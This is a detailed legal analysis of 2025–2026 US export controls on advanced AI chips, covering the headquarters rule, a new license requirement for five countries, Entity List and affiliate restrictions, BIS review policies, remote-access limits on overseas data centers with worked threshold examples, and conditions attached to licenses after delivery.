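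The exclusion removes only the five-country requirement. The headquarters rule would still require a license for a buyer in Singapore whose headquarters is in California but whose ultimate parent is in Beijing, even though the buyer would appear to qualify as US-headquartered.

### The buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent

The headquarters rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS introduced it in its October 2023 package, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarizes. At that time, the rule applied to companies from Macau and from 22 countries under a US arms embargo. It took effect on 17 November 2023 in § 744.23(a)(3) and covered both tiers of chips.

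Exporters cannot rely on the recipient's physical location alone, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out. A Chinese carmaker's research office in Munich passes the country check but needs a license under the headquarters rule. The headquarters rule does not apply to a German carmaker's plant in Shanghai, because the parent is German, but the country check does because the plant is in China.

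A seller therefore has to trace ownership up to the buyer's ultimate parent company. This is easy when a public company owns all of a subsidiary and much harder when several investment funds own the buyer. BIS's guidance of May 2026 uses the term "ultimate parent company" without specifying what percentage of shares makes a shareholder a parent. A company 90% owned by one Chinese shareholder is an easy case. If a Chinese investor holds 40% and hundreds of others hold the rest, the seller would do well to ask BIS before shipping.

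### The dispute over a gap in the headquarters rule

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters rule for top-tier chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6 and merged it into the new worldwide license requirement. A separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers seemed unnecessary when every foreign buyer needed a license. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new compliance requirements, but it did not change the text. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), companies were then unsure whether BIS had also suspended the older controls on Chinese-owned buyers.

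The doubt concerned the strongest chips. BIS had left the requirement for the weaker tier in § 744.23, outside the worldwide requirement. A cautious company might therefore have refused to sell a weaker chip to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia but been unsure whether it could sell the same buyer an H100.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that the administration's decisions had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the license requirement for companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 or Macau still applied everywhere outside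 the United States. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements had never covered it. The guidance also gave existing data center operators some relief for chips they already had.

A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had "been in place since 2023". But Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a dispute within the government over whether the administration had accidentally left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The Tech Times account needs some caution, because it says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, when only about a year passed between BIS's announcement in May 2025 and the guidance. It also attributes a sentence to the guidance that does not appear there.

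As written, section 742.6 required a license to send top-tier chips to anyone abroad, including Chinese-owned companies. It was unclear how much of that requirement BIS had promised not to enforce. A seller could argue that the only provision still covering its sale came from the Diffusion Rule, and that BIS had said it would not enforce what was new in that rule. BIS could answer that the obligation existed before the rule, which had moved it to a different place in the regulations.

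The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a stronger argument for sales after 15 January 2026. On that date, it published a rule stating that it was maintaining a presumption of denial for companies with parents in Country Group D:5 or Macau, including companies located elsewhere. BIS would have had no applications to deny if these companies could buy without a license. A seller that shipped to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore between May 2025 and the rule's publication therefore has a better excuse than one that shipped in the spring of 2026.

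The argument now matters mainly for past sales. In the November 2026 rule, BIS describes the headquarters rule as a license requirement that applies "at present".

### Listed companies, military users and affiliates

A seller may also need a license because of who the buyer is, even if the buyer has no connection to a D:5 country. These requirements come mainly from the Entity List. Each entry specifies which items require a license, and many entries cover everything subject to the EAR. A seller could therefore need a license to send a listed company in Germany an AI chip or even an ordinary power supply. BIS also keeps a Denied Persons List of people and companies it has barred from dealing in items subject to the EAR.

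Separate rules restrict certain items for military end users, such as armed forces and companies that support them, in countries including China and Russia. BIS names some of these users on its Military End-User List, but the list is incomplete, and the rules still apply if a seller knows that an unlisted customer is a military end user. For controlled AI chips, these rules largely overlap with the country check because a sale to China or Russia already needs a license. They matter more when an exemption would otherwise apply. BIS states in its UAE rule that approval to receive AI chips without a license does not override the restrictions on end uses and end users.

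The rules for companies owned by listed parties may change soon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally applied an Entity List entry to the named company and not automatically to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed parties together own at least 50%. About six weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

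If BIS lets the suspension of the Affiliates Rule end, the rule will affect AI chips less than other goods. The headquarters rule already requires a license for these chips when the buyer is a listed Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia. The Affiliates Rule would also cover buyers that the headquarters rule can miss, such as a German company in which two listed companies from different countries each own 25%. A seller that signs a contract in December 2026 for delivery in February should check for such owners now, because the rules in force at shipment will apply.

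### How BIS reviews applications

BIS's review policy affects whether an application is worth making. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse a license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

This presumption of denial applies to nearly all resales to or within D:5 countries and Macau, and to resales elsewhere to companies covered by the headquarters rule. In January 2026, BIS created an exception for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS reviews these applications case by case if the exporter meets many conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States.

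A foreign reseller cannot use this policy. If a dealer in Taiwan wants to ship H200s from its warehouse to a customer in Shanghai, the shipment is a reexport and faces a presumption of denial. A company in Shanghai that received H200s under a US license faces the same presumption if it wants to sell them to another company in China, because that sale is an in-country transfer. The policy also treats a Chinese company more favorably in China than abroad. Its Shanghai office can receive H200s from the United States after a case-by-case review, but its Singapore office faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

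Under the June 2026 text, high-bandwidth memory has a different license policy. BIS applies a presumption of approval to a company in a D:5 country or Macau if its headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside those places, and a presumption of denial to other companies there. A German carmaker's plant in Shanghai would therefore have a good chance of getting a license for the memory, but not for a server that contains a controlled processor.

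Each company's entry on the Entity List states the license review policy for that company. For the UAE, BIS says it intends to look favorably on exports of chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati investment company, but it decides requests to join the approved list case by case.

BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule does not give a review policy for the five added countries or for ordinary buyers in D:1 and D:4, so applicants have to look in the amended § 742.6(b)(10). Older copies of that section contain the Diffusion Rule's presumption of approval up to a quota for each country, a system that BIS never enforced and has now abolished. A Malaysian company relying on an older copy might therefore expect an easy approval. If the buyer in Malaysia or Cambodia has a parent in D:5, the presumption of denial applies anyway, because the January 2026 policy takes priority when an application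 falls under more than one review policy.

### Four resales

The following examples involve a used server that contains top-tier chips and is subject to the EAR. None of the buyers is on a restricted list, no license exception applies, and no data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies covered by the headquarters rule.

| Resale | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
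| From Japan to a Malaysian company | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
| Within Singapore, to a US cloud company's subsidiary | No, if the seller meets the reporting requirements | The buyer's ultimate parent is in the United States |
| Within Germany, to a Chinese-owned company | Yes | The headquarters rule applies worldwide |
| Within Germany, to a German-owned company | No | Neither the destination nor the buyer requires one |

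A Japanese company selling an AI server to a buyer in Malaysia needs a license because Malaysia is a controlled destination, even if the company has never had an American customer. BIS would not have enforced a license requirement if the same shipment had arrived a month before the November 2026 rule. If the Malaysian buyer has a Chinese parent, the sale also needs a license under the headquarters rule, and BIS will review the application with a presumption of denial.

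The sale within Singapore is an in-country transfer in one of the five countries, but the exclusion covers the buyer because its parent is American. The seller's nationality makes no difference, so a Singaporean or Chinese seller could make the sale on the same terms. If the cloud company's subsidiary instead sold to a Singaporean bank, the sale would require a license.

Germany is not a controlled destination for these chips, but a sale within Germany still needs a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. This applies even if the buyer is a German company with German managers and staff. BIS will review the license application with a presumption of denial.

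Transferring the server within Germany to a German-owned company does not require a license, but the seller has to find out who owns the buyer to know this. If the buyer later sends the server to its own subsidiary in Singapore, the shipment is a reexport to one of the five countries and requires a license because the subsidiary's parent is German rather than American.

### Why these five countries

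BIS justified the five-country requirement by citing the risk of diversion, in which chips reach users or countries that BIS has not allowed. It calls the risk in the five countries "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another.

The best argument for a country-wide license requirement is that the headquarters rule relies on the seller to find out who owns the buyer. A Chinese company that buys through a local shell company with hired directors may pass the seller's check. If every sale to a non-American buyer in Malaysia needs a license, BIS can examine the buyer before the chips arrive, using intelligence that a server dealer does not have.

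TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, says that Chinese AI developers have favored these four countries as places to reach restricted Nvidia hardware. Many Chinese companies did so by renting chips in local data centers, a practice that BIS's earlier advice treated as outside the EAR. The chips stayed where the seller had sent them, and BIS now addresses such rentals through its control on remote access. These rentals are therefore weak evidence that a hospital in Kuala Lumpur should need a license to buy a server.

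TechSpot also reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. The figure includes some of Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan and China, and it does not show how many chips went to Singapore or how many left again.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries. It also asks how much of the problem BIS could have solved by enforcing existing controls better. Singapore is a center for technology distribution, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, but the article notes that such facts do not prove that a country tolerates illegal trade. US authorities are investigating Singapore-based Megaspeed International over possible violations of the chip controls,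 though BIS does not name it as a reason for the rule.

This objection is strongest for Brazil. The reports of Chinese demand concern Southeast Asia, and Bureaucracy Times describes Brazil only as a large market with growing technology infrastructure. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, but without it, outsiders cannot tell why Brazil is on the list and other countries with large data center markets are not.

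The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers is also hard to justify by the risk of diversion alone. An American parent is easier for the US government to penalize, but having one does not show that a subsidiary in Jakarta guards its servers better than a Japanese or German company there. In practice, the exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local and allied competitors, which must wait for a license before they can expand.

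### The reaction in the region

Singapore's government was reviewing the new controls by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

A week after the rule took effect, TechSpot reported that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The report relies on unnamed sources who spoke to the *Financial Times*, and Nvidia declined to comment. The sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, which would determine how long the pause lasted. The report does not mention a pause for Brazil.

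As described, the pause is broader than the law requires. The rule allows sales to US-headquartered buyers without a license and lets other buyers apply for one, but the report mentions no exception for either group. A supplier may still find it safer to stop everything for a few weeks than to sort thousands of orders by their buyers' ultimate parents under a rule that took effect the day BIS published it.

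Data center companies also complain about a lack of instructions. An executive at one cloud provider told the *Financial Times* that there was "no guidance on execution" for the license that providers with Chinese customers now need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to administer the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

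Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Two of the sources said some of the project's bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit because of the disruption. Chinese demand has paid for much of the recent data center construction in Malaysia and Indonesia, so other projects there could also lose credit.

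## When a data center's customers make a license necessary

Before 19 November 2026, a data center abroad could usually rent its chips to a Chinese company over the internet without a US license. Section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added in the November 2026 rule, now requires a license if the amount of computing power is large enough. Taking on a new customer can therefore count as an in-country transfer (a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country), even though the chips don't move.

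### The earlier opinions on cloud computing

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations applied to renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the service itself was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer exported the results of its calculations, the provider would not normally be the exporter. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, observed that BIS's early cloud opinions put the burden of compliance on the user.

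The 2009 answer had limits. Sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer was still an export. US persons also could not knowingly provide computing power that would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, because § 744.6 restricts services as well as goods. BIS relied on the facts in the company's letter, which described customers storing data or running "pre-determined programs" that the provider could not see. Reserving a thousand processors for one customer to train a language model differs considerably from those facts.

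DeButts (2014) counts three Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2011 opinion dealt with cloud providers' foreign IT staff. The 2014 opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, dealt with an online store whose customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government using an encryption program that it might have needed a license to download. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that this position did not protect a provider that also gave the user code, a software license key or controlled technology.

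The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already restricted remote use of some computers by 2009. One license exception allowed these computers to be sent abroad if no nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria used them, in person or remotely. BIS wrote that year that this condition still applied if the owner used the computer to provide a service not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. But it did not apply the condition to clouds that spread work over many machines if nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. Operators have much the same difficulty matching customers to machines under § 744.24.

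### Which chips, customers and data centers the control covers

Section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer certain items if the party doing so has knowledge that they will go into a data center serving companies covered by the headquarters rule. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the items are chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, the related .z entries, and associated software and technology. They include both tiers of processor but not high-bandwidth memory under 3A090.c.

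The knowledge condition applies at the time of the transaction and includes awareness of a high probability. A server dealer probably has knowledge once a buyer says it expects to rent most of a new hall to a developer in Shenzhen, even if the developer has not signed a contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 or Macau. These checks are wider than the license test. They should reveal a Chinese investor with a 20% stake, but that investor would not make the customer a covered company unless it was the customer's ultimate parent.

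The control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a covered company, so an operator cannot avoid it by using an intermediary. If a Norwegian data center rents chips to an Irish reseller that rents them to a company in Beijing, the Beijing company has indirect access. The word "for" also seems to cover a German software firm that rents chips to train a model on a Chinese client's behalf. It is less clear whether the control applies when a Chinese company buys answers from an AI model that someone else runs. The customer never controls a processor, but the data center does calculations for it. Under the 2014 opinion this would not have been an export of software, and an operator with a lot of such business should ask BIS whether the control covers it now.

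The control applies to data centers in any foreign country, including countries like Germany where an ordinary sale needs no license. It also covers American-owned data centers, because BIS excludes US-headquartered companies only from the five-country requirement. An American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, for example, would need a license to rent enough chips to ByteDance.

A data center in Virginia appears to fall outside § 744.24, because BIS describes the control as covering "overseas data centers", and a chip that stays in the United States undergoes no export, reexport or in-country transfer. On this reading, a Chinese developer that could not rent 5,000 chips in Norway without a license could rent them in Virginia without one, unless another US law prevented it.

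### The threshold in numbers of chips

The control begins above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance of the chips added together. With the H100's TPP of 15,824, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips.

An operator can therefore provide up to 758 H100s without exceeding the threshold. If each server holds eight chips, the maximum is 94 full servers. The limit varies by chip. With a TPP of 4,800 each, 2,500 chips reach exactly 12,000,000, while 380 chips twice as fast as the H100 exceed it.

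The threshold applies to the computing power available to covered customers, not to the data center's total. Morrison Foerster says the control applies when "access" exceeds the threshold, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating these customers' computing power from everyone else's. A data center with 20,000 H100s could set aside 700 for a Chinese company and remain below the limit. But if the company's jobs could run on any of the 20,000, BIS might say that the company had access to all of them.

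It is also uncertain whether an operator has to add its covered customers' computing power together, though it is safer to assume so. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Three unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each are all below the limit if it applies to each customer, but if it applies to their total, the operator is at almost twice the limit.

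TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 759 H100s for an hour exceeds it, while one who rents 758 for a year does not, despite getting about 6.6 million chip-hours to the first customer's 759. BIS could correct this by adding a minimum duration or by counting chip-hours.

### How linked data centers count together

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing one system between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so buildings in different countries can count as linked.

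Suppose an operator provides a Chinese company with 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand. The Malaysian site provides about 7.9 million TPP and the Thai site about 6.3 million. If the sites work as one system, the total is about 14.2 million and the operator needs a license. Two sites that share only a billing system probably do not work as one system. The answer is less clear if they balance workloads but keep their data separate, because the description joins the three features with "and".

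A customer can still divide its business among unrelated operators. A Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of five companies gets 3,500 chips, and none of the five exceeds the limit if their data centers are not linked. Training one large model across five sites would be slow and awkward. Running finished models would work much better, because each site can serve users independently.

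### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

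Applying the exception is difficult because the same chips can also train a language model. In the 2008 request that led to BIS's first cloud opinion, the company said that a provider could not see which application a customer was running. An operator that relies on the exception needs some way to find out. A written promise from the customer would help, but the operator still would not know if the customer switched overnight from running recommendations to training a model.

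Mixed use can make it unclear which chips count toward the threshold. When a tenant uses 600 H100s for recommendations and 300 for a language model, the operator is well below the threshold if only the 300 count, but above it if all 900 do. A cautious operator would keep the two groups of chips separate and ask BIS before excluding the 600 from the count.

BIS's reasoning for the exception is also open to question, because BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the control but exempts the systems that decide what social media users see. BIS could answer that it is concerned about people using advanced models to produce disinformation, and that TikTok's ordinary recommendations do not need such models.

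### US-made parts and license review

For the uses it covers, § 744.24 removes the de minimis allowance for foreign-made products containing US parts. Morrison Foerster describes a "see-through" provision under which a covered US-origin item remains controlled after it becomes part of a foreign product. A seller cannot rely on de minimis if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited use. If a Malaysian manufacturer puts an Arizona-made AI chip into a server, the chip can need a license even if it accounts for only 15% of the server's value. Removing the allowance matters less for chips made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule already covers most of them.

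BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, so an operator applying to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company faces no presumption of denial. Under the headquarters rule, the same company would face that presumption if it tried to buy the chips in Norway. One possible reason for the difference is that an operator can disconnect a tenant, whereas a seller usually cannot get a chip back. Other requirements still apply to new chips, so a Malaysian operator buying servers for Chinese customers would also need a license for Malaysia.

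### A new tenant takes an operator over the limit

A hypothetical data center in Norway bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and needed no license. It rents 500 of them to a company with a parent in Shenzhen and 1,200 to Norwegian and German companies. In December 2026, a company with a parent in Beijing asks to rent the remaining 300.

| Covered customer | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tenant, parent in Shenzhen | 500 | 7,912,000 |
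| New tenant, parent in Beijing | 300 | 4,747,200 |
| Total | 800 | 12,659,200 |

If the two tenants count together, the operator needs a license before it starts the new service. The chips it rents to Norwegian and German companies do not count toward the limit. The operator could offer the new tenant 258 chips instead of 300, which would keep the total at 758, just below the limit. If it applies for a license, it should probably include all 800 chips, because the Shenzhen company's 500 also count toward the limit.

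An operator can exceed the limit without signing a new customer. If a Beijing group bought one of the German tenants, that tenant's chips would start to count, even though its contract and its work had not changed. Replacing the Shenzhen company's 500 chips with chips twice as fast would also push the total over the limit, since the new chips would provide 15,824,000 TPP. A careful operator would therefore require tenants to report changes of ownership, and would repeat the calculation before every upgrade.

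### Who applies when the customers change

At the original sale, the party exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips must obtain the license if it has the necessary knowledge. If the data center's customers change later, the Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty on whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator. In the example above, the Norwegian operator would have to apply.

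The owner and the operator are often different companies. A leasing company may own the servers while a cloud company runs them and chooses the customers. The cloud company is the natural license applicant because it knows who the customers are and how many chips each one uses. In other cases, a property company supplies the building and electricity, and its tenants bring their own servers. The property company may not know whom those tenants serve, yet someone could call it the data center's operator. BIS names several possible applicants without ranking them, so these companies should agree in their contracts on who checks customers and who applies.

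### Services that began before the rule

Data centers that were already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies before the rule's publication must obtain a license within 90 days of its effective date, by 17 February 2027, to continue. They must have the license by then, so an operator that applies in the final week will probably miss the deadline. The 90 days do not apply to the Norwegian operator, because its total was below the limit before the new tenant arrived.

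An operator that continues the service without a license will "face future export restrictions". This sanction is odd if the service is an unlicensed transfer, because violating the EAR can already bring penalties. The definition of an in-country transfer may explain the wording. It requires a change in end use or end user, and a data center that keeps serving the same customer in the same way changes neither. BIS may therefore have doubted that it could treat continued service as a violation, though it can still refuse the operator new chips.

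### The dispute over regulating remote access

The government argues that renting a chip is similar to owning one. A developer in Beijing that cannot buy 800 H100s could rent them in Malaysia and train the same model. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule aligns the controls on remote access more closely with those on physical shipments. A customer that rents chips has less control than an owner, since it cannot move them or install them in a weapon, and the operator can cut off its access at any time. These differences matter little for training a model, because the customer can keep the model after the rental ends.

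News coverage linked the rule to Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China (Tang 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). The case is weak evidence that rentals need a control, because sending the chips to China already required a license. If the suspicion is correct, BIS had trouble enforcing an existing control.

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in public comments. An operator could object that 759 H100s are a small part of a large modern data center, and that nobody has explained why danger begins at that number. Someone who wants tighter controls could object that a Chinese developer can rent from several operators and stay below the limit at each. BIS says it is targeting a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. It could add that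 a fixed number lets operators apply the threshold without inspecting their customers' work.

Companies could not comment on the threshold before it took effect because the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing services need their licenses, so BIS is unlikely to change the threshold in time to help them.

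An operator can use BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions to contest the agency's statements about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. BIS can answer that it was describing a service and never approved the shipment of chips to a data center built for one Chinese customer. It also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The operator has a stronger argument if it ran an ordinary cloud with many customers, and a weaker one if it bought chips on a Chinese company's behalf and gave that company sole use of them. The disagreement makes the 90-day period riskier because an operator applying for a license has to describe an existing service that BIS may regard as a past violation.

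**Authority over a service.** The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over items, and BIS said in 2009 that providing computing power sends no item to the user. A critic could conclude that BIS needs a new law from Congress to regulate cloud rentals. BIS has drafted § 744.24 to avoid this objection. The license is for exporting, reexporting or transferring the chip, and the rental counts only as the chip's end use. The EAR already restrict goods because of their intended use, such as work on weapons, so BIS's argument is convincing when a seller ships new chips to a data center that it knows will serve Chinese companies.

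The argument is less convincing when the chips are already in place. Training a language model for a company in Beijing involves the same work as training one for a company in Oslo, so BIS has to argue that the customer's identity alone changes the use. If that were true of every rental, each new cloud customer would cause an in-country transfer, which BIS has never claimed. BIS can reply that § 744.24 defines one particular use in terms of its customers and volume, and that starting this use is a change. A court might accept that, but it would have to read "end use" more broadly than its ordinary meaning.

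Operators will have to take most of these questions to BIS, although it did not write the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's licensing staff will have to decide whether two Chinese tenants count together and how to treat a recommender system that shares its chips with a language model.

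## What a license or exemption allows after delivery

A license for an AI chip approves a particular transaction. It does not give the buyer permanent permission to resell the chip or use it for other purposes, so a company that received its servers lawfully may still need a new license to sell them. Exemptions are similarly limited, since most depend on who receives the chip or why it is moving.

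### What a license covers

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a license covers the items, end uses and parties described in the application and any letters of explanation, unless a condition narrows its scope. If a supplier has a license to send a Thai cloud company 1,000 H100s for a translation service in Bangkok, the license does not cover a delivery to a nearby hospital, even for a harmless use. The supplier also cannot send more than 1,000 chips, although § 750.11 allows the total price to exceed the amount on the license by up to 25% when the license is issued for a number of units.

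Licenses generally last four years under § 750.7(g), unless BIS sets a different period. The term limits how long the supplier can ship. If the Thai company has received only 600 chips when the license expires, the supplier needs a new license to ship the other 400, but the company can keep using the 600 unless a condition requires it to stop.

BIS relies on what the applicant tells it, and a license obtained by hiding a material fact is void from the day BIS issued it. If the supplier had concealed that the cloud company's ultimate parent was in China, all of its deliveries would have been unlicensed.

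The license does not pass to a new owner with the servers. *§ 750.10 Transfers of licenses for exports* requires a licensee to get written approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before transferring its license to another company. That company must be subject to US jurisdiction and take over responsibility for shipping the goods out of the United States. BIS allows only one transfer per license, and only for exports from the United States. A Thai company that buys the cloud company's servers therefore cannot take over the license used to export them to Bangkok.

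### How conditions bind the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches some conditions to licenses routinely and writes others for a particular transaction. Its *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain several standard conditions, including a ban on resale or transfer without the US government's prior authorization. Under another, nationals of embargoed countries may not have access to the licensed items unless the applicant specifically requested it. The FAQs mainly cover sharing technology with foreign staff, but BIS bases its answer about resale on § 750.7(a), which applies equally to chips. Special conditions for a data center might restrict its remote customers, set security standards or require reports to BIS.

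The buyer is usually not the applicant and may never have dealt with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so the applicant must tell the other parties named on the license what it covers and which conditions apply to them. Any certifications the buyer signs for the application also have legal force, because § 748.1 of BIS's *Part 748* incorporates them into the regulations. General Prohibition Nine, in part 736, forbids anyone to violate the terms of a license. The Thai company would therefore itself violate the EAR if it ignored a condition that its supplier passed on.

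Getting a buyer to accept these conditions by contract can be difficult. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that the parties instead promise to give each other the accurate information each needs to comply with its own laws. The supplier could then learn who uses the chips, but the customer would not be bound by contract to follow the US conditions.

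### Selling chips that arrived under a license

If the Thai cloud company wants to sell 200 of its H100s to a Thai hospital, it needs a new license because the sale is an in-country transfer in one of the five added countries and the hospital has no US parent. The supplier could have avoided the need for a second license by naming the hospital as a later buyer in the original application. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in 2025 and the first half of 2026, so an owner planning to replace its servers has reason to look for a buyer well in advance.

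A sale to a German-owned company in Germany is less clear. Neither the destination nor the buyer makes a license necessary, but the standard condition on the cloud company's license forbids resale without authorization. Read literally, the condition covers every resale. BIS explains it more narrowly, saying that a license authorizes only the transactions in the application, so a resale outside the application "is not authorized under the license". Under that explanation, the condition would not affect a sale that needs no license. The literal reading is safer because a condition can be stricter than the general rules. The cloud company should get BIS's answer in writing before it ships.

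Servers bought without a license have no license conditions, but their owner must still follow the rules in force when it sells them. For example, a Malaysian company that bought H100s in early 2025 now needs a license to sell them to another company in Malaysia.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that, under BIS's May 2026 guidance, bona fide data center operators that otherwise comply with the EAR do not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips they already have. "Disposal" probably does not include selling the chips, because General Prohibition Ten, which restricts dealings in items connected with a violation, lists selling and disposing separately. A sale also creates a new end user, and the guidance does not exempt that user from the license requirement.

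### The January 2026 policy for China

Under the January 2026 policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200, an exporter in the United States still needs a license to sell them. To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that it meets the conditions BIS published in the Federal Register (2026).

Some of these conditions apply only until the chips leave. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Only a sample of the chips has to undergo the required laboratory test. BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year.

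Other conditions concern what the Chinese buyer does with the chips afterwards:

- The chips cannot go to military or military-intelligence users, or toward nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- The buyer must screen its customers so that these users, and certain parties under US restrictions, cannot reach the chips remotely.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
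- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security.

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai receives H200s under such a license and plans to rent them to 20 Chinese companies. All 20 must be on the exporter's list. A German company renting the same chips would need to be listed only if its ultimate parent was in one of the eight places. The certification does not address a 21st Chinese customer who arrives a year later. Since a license covers only the parties and uses in the application, the cloud company should ask the exporter to clear the new customer with BIS first.

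**Models trained on the chips.** If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer the weights of models trained on the licensed chips to recipients that the license does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes the transfer. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Read literally, this condition would stop a Chinese developer from training a model on rented H200s and publishing its weights. A developer that bought its own H200s and rented none of them out could publish the same model without breaching the condition. BIS may not have intended this difference, which favors companies rich enough to own their chips.

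The buyer and its customers must not give military users or the other excluded parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. This is easy to promise for a model that a bank uses internally but much harder for a public chatbot, since a military researcher could open an account under an ordinary name.

Morgan Lewis describes a debate in industry, Congress and the executive branch over whether the conditions are too weak or so strict that they make sales practically impossible. Both criticisms have some merit. The conditions on model weights and remote access are demanding as written, but the exporter depends on the buyer for most of the information, and US officials have limited means of checking it in the buyer's country. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of each certification, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

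The policy also leaves the Chinese buyer with few ways to sell its chips, because the presumption of denial still applies to resales within China. Shipping the chips back to the United States is easier, because that is not a reexport.

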